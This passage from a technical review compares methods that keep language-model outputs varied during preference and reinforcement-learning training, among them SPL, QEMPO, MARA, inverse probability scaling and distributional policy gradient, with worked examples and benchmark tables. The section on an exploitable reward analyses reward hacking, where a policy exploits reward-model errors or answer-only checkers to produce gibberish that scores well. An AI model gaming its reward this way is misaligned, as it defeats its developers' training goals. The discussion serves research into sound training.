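| Hot chocolate | 30% | 40% | 32% |

Token temperature changes the 70:30 split to √0.7 : √0.3, or about 60:40, but doesn't change the even choice after "iced", so hot chocolate goes from the least likely reply to the most likely. Whole-response temperature takes the square root of the probability of each complete reply, which can't change how the replies rank. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of the per-token normalising sums is the same for every response.

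In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used whole-response temperatures below 1 with no reward and no training. This amounts to an SPL target of π_ref^(γ/η) with η < γ. A model can't sample from this target directly because each token's probability depends on every way the text could continue. Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly rewriting a response from a random point and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. This method nearly matched GRPO on mathematics problems and beat it on some other tasks.

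Slocum and colleagues mostly use temperatures above 1, and count the preserved order as an advantage over token temperature. But preserving the order of individual responses does not guarantee readable text, because there are vastly more gibberish strings than fluent ones. A rough illustration uses 2 nats of entropy per token for fluent text, a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and an average base-model log-probability of −15 for a random token. At η/γ = 2, all the fluent strings of 100 tokens have a combined base-model weight of about e^100, and all the random strings about e^330. With η = 0.2, fluent text would need a reward advantage of 46 to match the total weight of the random strings.

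The exact target at that setting would therefore be mostly gibberish. Slocum and colleagues report that their models never wrote mainly nonsense, even at η/γ = 11, so the trained policies must be far from the target. This is most likely because the pairwise loss compares only responses in the dataset, nearly all of them fluent, and never rewards the policy for producing random strings. Their experiments therefore test the pairwise loss much more directly than they test the objective behind it.

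### Variety and quality in conversation

For the first experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They fixed γ at 0.1 and tried eight values of η/γ from 1, which is DPO, to 11. They mainly compared the results with DPO at token temperatures up to 1.5. They also combined higher temperatures with top-k, top-p and min-p, three common filters that discard unlikely tokens.

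They measured quality by win rate on Arena-Hard (500 mostly technical queries), the score from a separate reward model, and cross-entropy to the base model. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and computed the distance between sentence embeddings. GPT-4o mini also rated how far the responses disagreed and how much their content varied. SPL had a better trade-off than plain token temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and a better trade-off than every filtered version in six.

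In stories about a doctor and a relative, DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia. At token temperature 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of code. SPL at η/γ = 2 varied the names and kept to real words, although one of its stories introduces a "Brenden" whose connection to the plot is hard to follow.

Slocum and colleagues also sampled 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass questionnaire. On the median statement, the positions in SPL's responses at η/γ = 2 varied about as much as those from DPO at token temperature 1.4, and more than those from ordinary DPO. They conclude that SPL can represent a wider range of views in proportion. The test supports the wider range but not the proportionality, because they did not compare the mix of positions with that of any real population.

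In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues also compare SPL with f-DPO, a family of methods that replace the reverse KL with other divergences. Using the same model and data, they tried seven settings from reverse KL to forward KL, and stopped there because the text beyond that point was incoherent. They describe SPL as always competitive with or better than the alternatives, but show the f-DPO results only as curves.

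### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

A model that can check its answers, or pass them to a checker, benefits from trying different approaches. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 128 attempts, raising p from 0.5% to 1% increases the chance of success from 47% to 72%, while lowering p from 20% to 15% makes almost no difference. Variety can therefore help on hard problems even if it lowers the average success rate.

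Slocum and colleagues tested this with a Mistral-7B model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on the UltraChat dataset. They trained it on UltraFeedback preference pairs with γ = 0.1 and sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a harder collection. The results for the hardest group in each were:

| Method | GSM8K, 1 sample | GSM8K, 128 samples | MATH, 1 sample | MATH, 128 samples |
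|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.43% | 48.8% | 0.86% | 28.0% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.24% | 54.1% | 0.85% | 30.6% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 0.59% | 21.7% | 0.35% | 21.3% |
| SPL, η/γ = 1.1 | 1.24% | 58.3% | 0.78% | 29.2% |
| SPL, η/γ = 1.2 | 0.91% | 43.1% | 0.85% | 31.9% |

The best SPL setting beat DPO by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 4 on MATH. It beat DPO with token temperature by 4 points on GSM8K and 1 on MATH. But the best ratio differed between the datasets, and on GSM8K the ratio of 1.2 did worse than ordinary DPO. Each hard group is only part of a set of 200 problems, so a handful of problems could account for a gap of a few points. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p filtering to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems.

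On easier problems, the extra variety lowered the success rate. With a single attempt at the easy GSM8K problems, DPO succeeded 34% of the time and SPL at η/γ = 1.1 only 24%. DPO also stayed ahead on the medium problems after 128 attempts, by 85% to 81% on GSM8K. The case for SPL here is strongest when problems are very hard and attempts take little compute.

### Confidence on multiple-choice questions

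A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Slocum and colleagues measured this on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using the probabilities each model gave to the letters A to D. DPO made calibration worse than in the fine-tuned starting model. SPL with a higher η/γ improved on both, with similar accuracy.

This result fits the theory, since a larger η reduces the magnification that makes a model overconfident. However, one-letter answers can't be used to test whether whole-response temperature has an advantage over token temperature, because the two are identical for a single token. Slocum and colleagues note that token temperature works well on multiple-choice questions, but their calibration comparison omits the natural baseline of DPO with a higher sampling temperature.

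### Why an intermediate setting worked best

Full proportionality requires η = 1, which is ten times γ in these experiments. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL performed best between the standard setting and η = 1. They attribute this to label noise, which some sharpening helps to correct.

Noise may well contribute, but their sweep can't isolate its effect. With γ fixed, raising η also reduces the exponent on the base model, γ/η, from 1 at the standard setting to 0.1 at η = 1. This weakens protection against bad text, which could explain the loss of quality instead. Raising η while keeping γ/η constant would separate the two explanations.

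Omura and colleagues mostly lowered the ratio η/γ instead, because users often get better answers from models at temperatures below 1. They trained a similar Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback three times at each setting. Lowering the ratio from 1 to 0.95 raised the score on the HumanEval programming test from 28.8 to 30.7, and lowering it to 0.9 raised the IFEval score from 59.6 to 60.9. The GSM8K score rose from 26.4 to 28.8, but this was within the variation between runs. Entropy fell as expected, from 1.32 at a ratio of 1 to 1.11 at 0.9.

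With many attempts per problem, the lower ratios did better on GSM8K, but a ratio of 1.1 did better on HumanEval after more than 100 attempts. Omura and colleagues suggest that precision matters more in mathematics because each problem has one answer, while many different programs can be correct. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. An entropy bonus was more useful on tasks with many correct solutions, and it helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but hurt on MATH500. If the number of correct solutions does matter in this way, the best ratio depends on the task as well as on how noisy the labels are.

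### Maximising entropy under a quality constraint

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, propose to specify the quality they want and let that determine the weight on entropy. Their method, QEMPO, is to

maximise H(π) subject to E[r(y)] ≥ R

where R is the average reward under the standard target. The Lagrangian is H(π) + λ(E[r] − R), and its optimum is proportional to e^(λr). This is the SPL target with γ = 0 and η = 1/λ. What is new is the way of setting the weight: the constraint would fix λ separately for each prompt.

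Requiring a minimum average reward doesn't prevent bad responses. In the drink example, the standard target with β = 1 has an average reward of 1.44 and writes nonsense 0.5% of the time. The policy with the highest entropy at that average has λ ≈ 0.8. It answers "coffee" 34% of the time, "tea" 47%, and nonsense 19%. It keeps the average reward the same by recommending the more popular drink more often.

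A second version, QEMPO-KL, adds the constraint KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K, where K is the KL of the standard target. With multipliers λ₁ for reward and λ₂ for KL, Pan and colleagues derive an optimum of the SPL form, with η = (1 + λ₂)/λ₁ and γ = λ₂/λ₁. Taken literally, the two constraints allow only the standard target, so entropy cannot increase. Any policy with a reward of at least R and a KL of at most K scores at least R − βK on the standard objective, which is the maximum, and only the standard target reaches it. The proof that QEMPO-KL has higher entropy assumes that the developer can choose λ₂, which in effect relaxes the constraints.

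Pan and colleagues chose the weights by hand. They set η to 0.004 for QEMPO, and η to 0.014 and γ to 0.01 for QEMPO-KL, which makes QEMPO-KL the same as SPL with an η/γ ratio of 1.4. They trained four models on UltraFeedback pairs, with β = 0.01 for the standard method, and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4o scored for quality. Each cell gives average diversity, then quality.

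| Model | Standard | SPL | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

QEMPO beat the standard method on both measures for all four models, though its lead in quality was tiny for the two larger ones. QEMPO-KL was always more diverse than the standard method but scored lower on quality for both Llama models. Pan and colleagues attribute SPL's uneven results to its separate treatment of entropy and cross-entropy. This treatment can't explain the gap between SPL and QEMPO-KL, because their pairwise losses are algebraically the same. The gap probably comes from the weights, but Pan and colleagues do not state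 which ones they used for SPL.

The theory doesn't explain QEMPO's success either. An η of 0.004 with no base model should sharpen preferences more than the standard β of 0.01. The theorem that QEMPO has higher entropy than QEMPO-KL requires λ to be at most λ₁/(1 + λ₂), which was about 71 in these runs, but λ was 250. As with SPL, the pairwise training seems to have stopped well short of the target.

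Pan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,000 mathematics problems. At first, entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply, which a working quality constraint should have prevented. They fixed this by applying the part of the loss that raises entropy only to correct answers. Both versions then did about as well as the standard method with one attempt per problem and better with many attempts, especially on the harder test sets.

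## Adjusting the reward so that good answers share probability

Soft Preference Learning changes the weights in the objective, but another approach changes the reward and leaves the objective and training loop as they are. Under the standard target, a response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), so a suitable change to r(y) can cancel the base model's contribution.

### Cancelling the base model above a threshold

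GX-Chen and colleagues use this cancellation in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold τ, and every response with a reward of at least τ counts as good. The good response with the highest base-model probability is the anchor, z. The new reward r̄(y) is

- r(y), if r(y) < τ
- r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), if r(y) ≥ τ

Every good response thus earns the anchor's reward plus a bonus, which is larger for responses that the base model finds less likely. Under the standard target, the weight of a good response becomes

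π_ref(y) · e^(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(z)/β) · π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) · e^(r(z)/β)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so all good responses have the same probability. Responses below the threshold keep their old weights. MARA therefore changes the target distribution without changing the penalty or the optimiser.

In the drink example, with β = 0.1 and τ = 1.3, coffee and tea both count as good, so MARA gives each 50%. The standard target gives coffee 13% and tea 87%, while people choose coffee 40% of the time and tea 60%. MARA gives any two good answers equal probability, so it does not match preferences. It suits tasks where an answer is either good enough or not, such as problems with an automatic checker.

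The developer samples a batch of responses, picks the anchor from the good ones, replaces their rewards and runs the usual update. The only extra inputs are the base model's log-probabilities, which the KL penalty already requires. Changing the anchor between batches shifts the rewards of all good responses equally, so it doesn't favour any of them. If the range of rewards is known, τ can be a constant. Otherwise, GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.

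Subtracting the KL penalty from the new reward gives a good response a net score of r(z) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(z)). The only part that depends on y is −β · log π(y), an entropy bonus with weight β. Conditional preference matching also removes the base model's influence and leaves an entropy bonus, but it does this for responses with high base-model probability rather than, as in MARA, those with high reward. MARA can therefore benefit an excellent answer that the base model rarely gives, which would fall below the threshold κ in conditional preference matching. However, MARA does not account for how much people prefer one good answer to another, and it depends on the reward being low for unreadable text.

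### MARA on digits, conversation and molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. The reward was 1 for either digit in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward gave only a single digit by the end of training. With MARA, many runs gave the two digits almost equally often and still learned the format.

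Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model favoured, but some settled on 2. The standard target cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because it keeps the base model's odds between equally rewarded answers. The objective also does little to prevent collapse when β is small. If the base model picks 1 in 80% of its valid answers, a policy that always answers 1 scores only 0.0002 below the optimum at β = 0.001. Chance and the training algorithm therefore largely determine the result.

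For a task without a checker, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations from the WildChat dataset, using a learned reward model. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt in NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's responses are, and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

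| Method | Score from second reward model | Word-sequence diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Semantic diversity, measured with sentence embeddings, fell below the base model's level under every method and was lowest for MARA with reverse KL, although MARA's project page describes it as improving diversity "with no loss in quality, exactly as the theory predicts". The reverse-KL version leads RLOO by only about one standard error in both score and distinct answers. The forward-KL version gave the best chat results, leading by about two standard errors, but it has weaker theoretical support because the cancellation above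 does not hold exactly for a forward-KL penalty. MARA did also work with that penalty in a small simulation.

The gains in drug design were small. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method for generating molecules, and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations. The number of different molecules scoring at least 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. By one measure, the molecules covered fewer structurally distinct groups on the first task (59, down from 67) and about the same number on the second.

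### Why training widens the gap between equally good answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the training process causes the collapse. They distinguish a response from its outcome, which is the result that determines the reward, such as the final number in a solution. Many responses can have the same outcome.

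Their analysis uses a simple policy that chooses directly among outcomes. Each outcome i has an adjustable score z_i, called a logit, and a probability p_i proportional to e^(z_i). If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, each logit changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = p_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is now the policy's average reward. The factor p_i is there because the policy samples common outcomes more often and so updates them more. The log-odds between two outcomes with the same reward r change at the rate (p_i − p_j)(r − r̄). As long as some other outcomes earn less, the more common of the two pulls ahead.

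In the earlier example, the model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time, by a rare method 2% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Under these equations, the odds of the common method over the rare one grow from 15:1 to about 200:1 by the time the error rate falls to 1%. The KL-regularised target would keep them at 15:1.

Regularisation and the optimisation algorithm can both affect whether this collapse happens, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling it inevitable regardless of either. A KL penalty prevents this drift at the optimum, although a small β pulls the policy towards that optimum only weakly. Natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities, changes the log-odds between answers i and j at the rate r_i − r_j, so equally good answers would keep their odds even without a penalty.

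In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue that without a KL penalty, the objective has no unique target, so it allows collapse but doesn't require it. Random sampling then causes the collapse. In their simulation with three correct outputs that began equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever one happened to be sampled more often. Once an answer is too rare to appear in a group of samples, training can no longer reinforce it.

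### Dividing the reward by an outcome's probability

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling (IPS), which replaces each reward r_i with r_i/p_i. The average scaled reward is Σ p_i · r_i/p_i = Σ r_i, which can be written as R. If training treats the p_i in the denominator as a fixed number, each logit changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = p_i · (r_i/p_i − R) = r_i − p_i · R

This is zero when p_i = r_i/R, so the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. An outcome's probability falls when it is above r_i/R and rises when it is below.

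Holding p_i fixed in the gradient is essential because the expected scaled reward is R for every policy that gives each outcome some probability, which would leave nothing to maximise. With p_i fixed, the update is R times the gradient step that reduces the forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. This has the same effect as supervised fine-tuning on outcomes drawn in proportion to their rewards. IPS therefore changes the policy that training aims for, as well as the path it takes to get there. If the developer keeps a KL penalty, the policy settles between the reward-proportional distribution and the base model.

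With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct outcome gets an equal share. With learned rewards, the scale matters more than in the standard objective. Rewards can't be negative, and adding a constant to all of them changes the target. For preference matching, a developer could replace each learned reward r with e^r, which would give each outcome its Plackett–Luce probability.

The policy's true outcome probabilities are usually unknown, so Sinha and colleagues estimate them from the group of responses that GRPO samples for each prompt. If 12 of 16 responses recommend coffee and 4 recommend tea, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25. If either drink earns a reward of 1, dividing by these estimates gives each coffee response 1.33 and each tea response 4, so the two drinks receive the same total reward. A floor, ε, on the estimated probability limits the reward for very rare outcomes.

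Counting outcomes instead of strings eases the paraphrase problem that affects preference matching, because nine ways of recommending tea all contribute to a single count for tea. MARA, by contrast, gives every good string equal probability, so if nine good strings recommend tea and one recommends coffee, it would recommend tea 90% of the time.

A small experiment tested this idea with two equally rewarded destinations on a grid, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO found both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite an entropy bonus. With IPS, the policy visited both about equally often. It still settled on a few paths to each, as expected, since IPS balances only outcomes.

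### Results with countable outcomes

Another grid test had several separate regions of high reward. The policy started in a corner, moved one step at a time and received a reward where it stopped. The two-dimensional grid had four best regions. GRPO and FlowRL, a method designed to match a reward distribution, both concentrated on one of them, while IPS covered all four and cut the distance from the reward-proportional target by 89%. On the four-dimensional grid, which had sixteen such regions, IPS cut the distance by only 29%.

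Sinha and colleagues ran their language model experiments on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers. A model must propose causal graphs that fit some observations, block structures that fit a view from above, or Boolean expressions that fit known inputs and outputs. They trained Gemma-3 4B with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and measured what fraction of all valid answers appeared among its samples.

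| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, averaged over five random seeds. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether GRPO lost variety or failed to gain it. The causal-graph result comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. With groups of 32 and the same ε, the figure was 25.6%. Even the worst combination reached 17.6%, slightly above GRPO.

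HypoSpace suits IPS because a program can list every valid answer and recognise duplicates. Lochab and colleagues tested a related idea on mathematics problems, where solutions are harder to sort into classes. They modified GRPO to penalise uneven probabilities among correct responses and used no KL penalty. Across three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this improved success over many attempts and kept single-attempt accuracy competitive. The largest gain on AIME 2024 was 10 percentage points with 64 attempts.

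The molecule results are less convincing evidence for IPS. On two drug-design tasks similar to those used for MARA, IPS found 7,371 and 1,478 molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 5,695 and 1 for REINVENT. But each batch contained only 64 molecules. If all of them were different, every estimated probability would be the same, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel the scaling. The gain could then have come from replacing REINVENT's algorithm with GRPO, and there was no run with plain GRPO to rule this out.

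### When outcomes rarely repeat

The same weakness affects any task with many more outcomes than samples. Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, tested it on two-dimensional grids of different sizes and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reward-proportional target, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

| Grid | Samples per group | GRPO | IPS | MIPS |
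|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 1,024 | 0.507 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 0.573 | 0.537 | 0.005 |
| 512 × 512 | 2,048 | 0.690 | 0.540 | 0.003 |

IPS is almost perfect when samples far outnumber outcomes, and not much better than GRPO when they don't. Marginal inverse probability scaling (MIPS) avoids counting by using the identity

P(outcome) = P(path) / P(path | outcome)

If a policy takes a path 2% of the time, and that path accounts for a tenth of all visits to its destination, the destination has a probability of 20%. The policy gives the path's probability, and a second trained model estimates its share of the visits. When Sandhu and colleagues divided the reward by the path's probability alone, the divergence on a 64 × 64 grid rose from 0.005 to 0.643, worse than GRPO's. Language models could have the same problem, because the probability of a response is easy to compute but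 can be a poor guide to the probability of its answer.

In a molecule-building task, 50,000 samples contained one distinct molecule with GRPO, 17 on average with IPS, and 45,794 with MIPS. MIPS had a lower average quality score than GRPO (4.47 compared with 6.54), and only 122 to 236 of its distinct molecules scored above 7 in each run, but GRPO and IPS found none that did.

Any reward-proportional target can give low average quality when many outcomes are mediocre. If four outcomes each have a reward of 2.6 and a thousand each have a reward of 0.1, the thousand together receive 91% of the probability. Sandhu and colleagues reduced this effect for molecules by using e^(8 × score) as the reward. The factor of 8 plays the same role as 1/β in the standard objective, so the developer still has to decide how strongly to favour the best outcomes. Sandhu and colleagues did not test MIPS on language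 models.

### A threshold in the wrong place

MARA's target can change abruptly with the threshold, as the drink example shows at β = 0.1.

| Threshold τ | Coffee | Tea | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 13% | 87% | 0.0001% |
| 1.3 | 50% | 50% | 0.0005% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With a threshold of 1.6, only tea counts as good. Tea is then its own anchor, so its reward stays the same and MARA has no effect. With a threshold of 0.6, nonsense also counts as good and becomes as likely as the drinks. A percentile threshold adapts to the rewards in a batch, but it always labels some responses good, even when all of them are wrong.

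IPS has no such threshold, so a small error in the reward causes only a small error in its target. However, the target depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 2 split the probability 33:67, but adding 10 to both rewards makes the split 48:52.

### An exploitable reward

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives nonsense a score of 1.4. Under the standard objective with β = 0.1, the nonsense would have a probability of 0.2%, because the base model rarely writes it. Under MARA with τ = 1.3, the probability would be 33%, because MARA does not penalise high-scoring text for being unlikely under the base model, even if the score is wrong.

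*SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, says in its review of earlier methods that weakening the KL penalty often destabilises training and leads to reward hacking or lower single-attempt accuracy. MARA's chat results are mildly reassuring, since scores from the second reward model also rose, but both reward models belong to the same Skywork family and may share some errors.

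Even an accurate checker can be exploited if it checks only the final answer, because it will accept any text that ends in the right number, even a page of random tokens. As with preference matching, MARA's exact target would then be mostly gibberish, though here the gibberish would end in correct answers. The developer would be relying on training to stop well short of that target.

With IPS, the number of gibberish strings matters less if they all count as one outcome. An exploit is more dangerous if it counts as a new outcome each time. A response whose outcome appears only once in a group of 16 has its reward multiplied by 16, or by 5 if ε is 0.2. Unusual mistakes by the reward model would therefore affect training more than common ones.

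### Text without clear outcomes

When a user asks for advice or a short story, the response has no final answer to count. If every response is treated as its own outcome, IPS reduces to ordinary GRPO. A developer could use another language model to sort responses by meaning, but the target probabilities would then depend on the categories. For example, if coffee and tea are equally good answers, each gets half the probability. Splitting tea into green and black gives tea two-thirds, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

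In an experiment on evolutionary trees, the measured diversity depended heavily on what counted as a distinct outcome. A million samples from the IPS policy contained about 264,000 different trees on average, but only 11 to 13 different branching patterns, with the rest of the variety in branch lengths. Sandhu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggest that future methods could account for how similar two outcomes are, instead of treating them as either identical or different.

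MARA needs no categories, so developers can apply it directly to open-ended text. But it equalises the probabilities of strings, and a policy can spread probability over many strings by rewording a few ideas. That may be why MARA increased the variety of word sequences in the chat experiment but did not improve semantic diversity.

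## Training towards the base model conditioned on a requirement

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation and inverse probability scaling replace the base model's relative probabilities of good answers. Other methods keep those relative probabilities and remove only the responses that fail a requirement, such as passing a proof checker or containing no insults. They train towards the base model's distribution conditioned on the requirement, and Bayes' rule gives that distribution exactly.

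### Bayes' rule and the KL penalty

Let v(y) be 1 if a response meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be the fraction of the base model's responses that meet it. Conditioning the base model on the requirement gives

π_filt(y) = π_ref(y) · v(y) / A

Researchers call this the filtered model. In the earlier mathematics example, the base model uses a common method 30% of the time and a rare one 2% of the time, so A is 0.32 and the filtered model uses the two methods 94% and 6% of the time. A developer could sample from the filtered model without training by drawing from the base model until a response passes, which takes about three attempts on average. The aim of training is to get the same result in one attempt.

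The filtered model is the closest distribution to the base model that always meets the requirement. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this with an identity that holds for every distribution q with no failing responses:

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π_filt) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for every q, so the total is smallest when q is the filtered model.

Conditioning also works when approval is uncertain. If p(y) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater approves of y, the base model conditioned on approval is π_ref(y)·p(y)/Z. This is the standard target for the reward r(y) = β·log p(y). If 40% of raters approve of coffee, 60% of tea and 20% of nonsense, conditioning on one rater's approval gives coffee a probability of 85%, tea 14% and nonsense 0.5%. These match the standard target at β = 1 in the drink example.

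If the reward stays at log p(y) while β shrinks, the target becomes proportional to π_ref(y)·p(y)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this is the base model conditioned on ten independent raters all approving, which gives tea a probability of 87%. A small β magnifies small majorities because it has the same effect as requiring many raters to all approve.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the standard objective with the base model as the prior, e^(r/β) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. Training is variational inference, which searches a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to the posterior in reverse KL. The paper recommends treating the choice of target and the method of approximating it as separate problems, because a model can fail at either one.

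Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF works because it matches a distribution rather than maximising reward. Pure reward maximisation would put all the probability on the best responses even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, while methods that match a distribution without reinforcement learning work well. The success of recent reasoning models trained without a KL penalty weakens the first point, although many of those models did lose diversity. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during RLHF.

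Conditioning the base model on a requirement preserves the relative probabilities of the outputs that meet it. Suppose the requirement is to name a real drink. If "coffee" makes up 90% of the base model's outputs that meet this requirement, the conditioned model also outputs "coffee" 90% of the time.

### Requirements on averages

Some requirements apply to a collection of texts rather than to any single one. For example, a developer may object if 93% of the biographies a model writes are about men, though a biography of a man is fine on its own. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced a method that handles requirements on collections as well as on individual texts.

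The developer defines features φ₁(y), φ₂(y) and so on, and gives each one a desired average. A feature might be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, with a desired average of 0.5. An average of 1 would make it a hard constraint on every text. Among all distributions with the desired averages, the target is the one with the lowest KL from the base model. When every constraint is an average, it has the form

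π_target(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …) / Z

Statisticians call this an exponential family. It has the same form as the standard target, with a weighted sum of features in place of r/β, but the desired averages determine the weights λ. The weight on a hard constraint would have to be infinite, so when every constraint is hard, Khalifa and colleagues use the filtered model directly.

For a single feature with values of 0 and 1, the weight has a simple formula. If 7.4% of a model's biographies are about women and the goal is 50%, the weight of each biography of a woman is multiplied by e^λ = 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5, so λ ≈ 2.53. The relative odds of any two biographies of women stay the same.

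With several features, the feature weights λ affect one another, so the developer has to fit them numerically. The procedure draws a large batch of texts from the base model and weights each text by e^(λ·φ), where λ·φ is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by that feature's weight. It then calculates the weighted average of each feature across the batch and adjusts λ by gradient descent until these averages are close to the desired ones. Fitting λ doesn't change the language model. Khalifa and colleagues stopped when the total squared error fell below 0.01, which would allow a single proportion to be off by 10 percentage points.

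Like the later proposal by Dierking and colleagues to specify a mix of views, this approach needs a reliable way to classify texts.

### Distributional policy gradient

The second step trains a policy to approximate the target by minimising the forward KL, KL(π_target‖π). If samples from the target were available, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Since they aren't, distributional policy gradient draws texts from another distribution, the proposal q, and corrects for the difference with importance weights:

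parameter change = step size × (π_target(y)/q(y)) × gradient of log π(y)

The weight is large for texts that the proposal produces too rarely and small for texts that it produces too often. Z appears in every weight, so for a single target it only rescales the step size and the developer can leave it out.

In the mathematics example, the weights change during training. The proposal is the base model at first, but later it might be a policy that uses the common method 80% of the time and the rare one 1% of the time.

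| Response | Target | Base model | Weight | Later policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common method | 93.75% | 30% | 3.1 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Rare method | 6.25% | 2% | 3.1 | 1% | 6.25 |
| Wrong | 0% | 68% | 0 | 19% | 0 |

In the first update, a batch of 100 samples contains about 30 solutions by the common method and 2 by the rare one, all with the same weight, so the update is the same as fine-tuning on the correct samples. With the later policy, the batch contains about 80 common solutions and 1 rare one, but the weights bring the ratio of their total influence back to 94:6. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct answer would leave the ratio at 80:1.

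The weights give the right update on average, but individual updates can be very noisy. A batch of 32 samples from the later policy has a 72% chance of containing no rare solution. When one does appear, it counts more than five times as much as a common solution. For long texts, the ratio π_target/q can vary by many orders of magnitude.

Rare requirements cause a related problem. The word "Wikileaks" appeared in about 8 of every 100,000 texts from GPT-2, the base model that Khalifa and colleagues used. With GPT-2 as the proposal, about one sample in 12,500 would have a weight above zero.

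Their solution is to adapt the proposal q during training. It starts as the base model, and the algorithm periodically estimates whether the current policy is closer than q to the target in forward KL. If so, the policy replaces q. A policy that has learned to write "Wikileaks" in 1% of its texts is a much better proposal than one that almost never does, so each replacement speeds up the next stage. The adaptive version converged faster in their comparison.

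### Balancing biographies

Khalifa and colleagues ran their main test of average constraints on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. They set a target for gender in one run and four targets for profession in another.

| Run | Subject of biography | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Professions | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
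| Professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Professions | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Professions | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

Every proportion moved towards its target, but the larger changes fell well short. The loose stopping rule for λ may explain much of the gap for women, since the fitted target could have been as low as 40%. The rule could explain at most half of the 20-point gap for science, so the policy had probably not reached the fitted target there.

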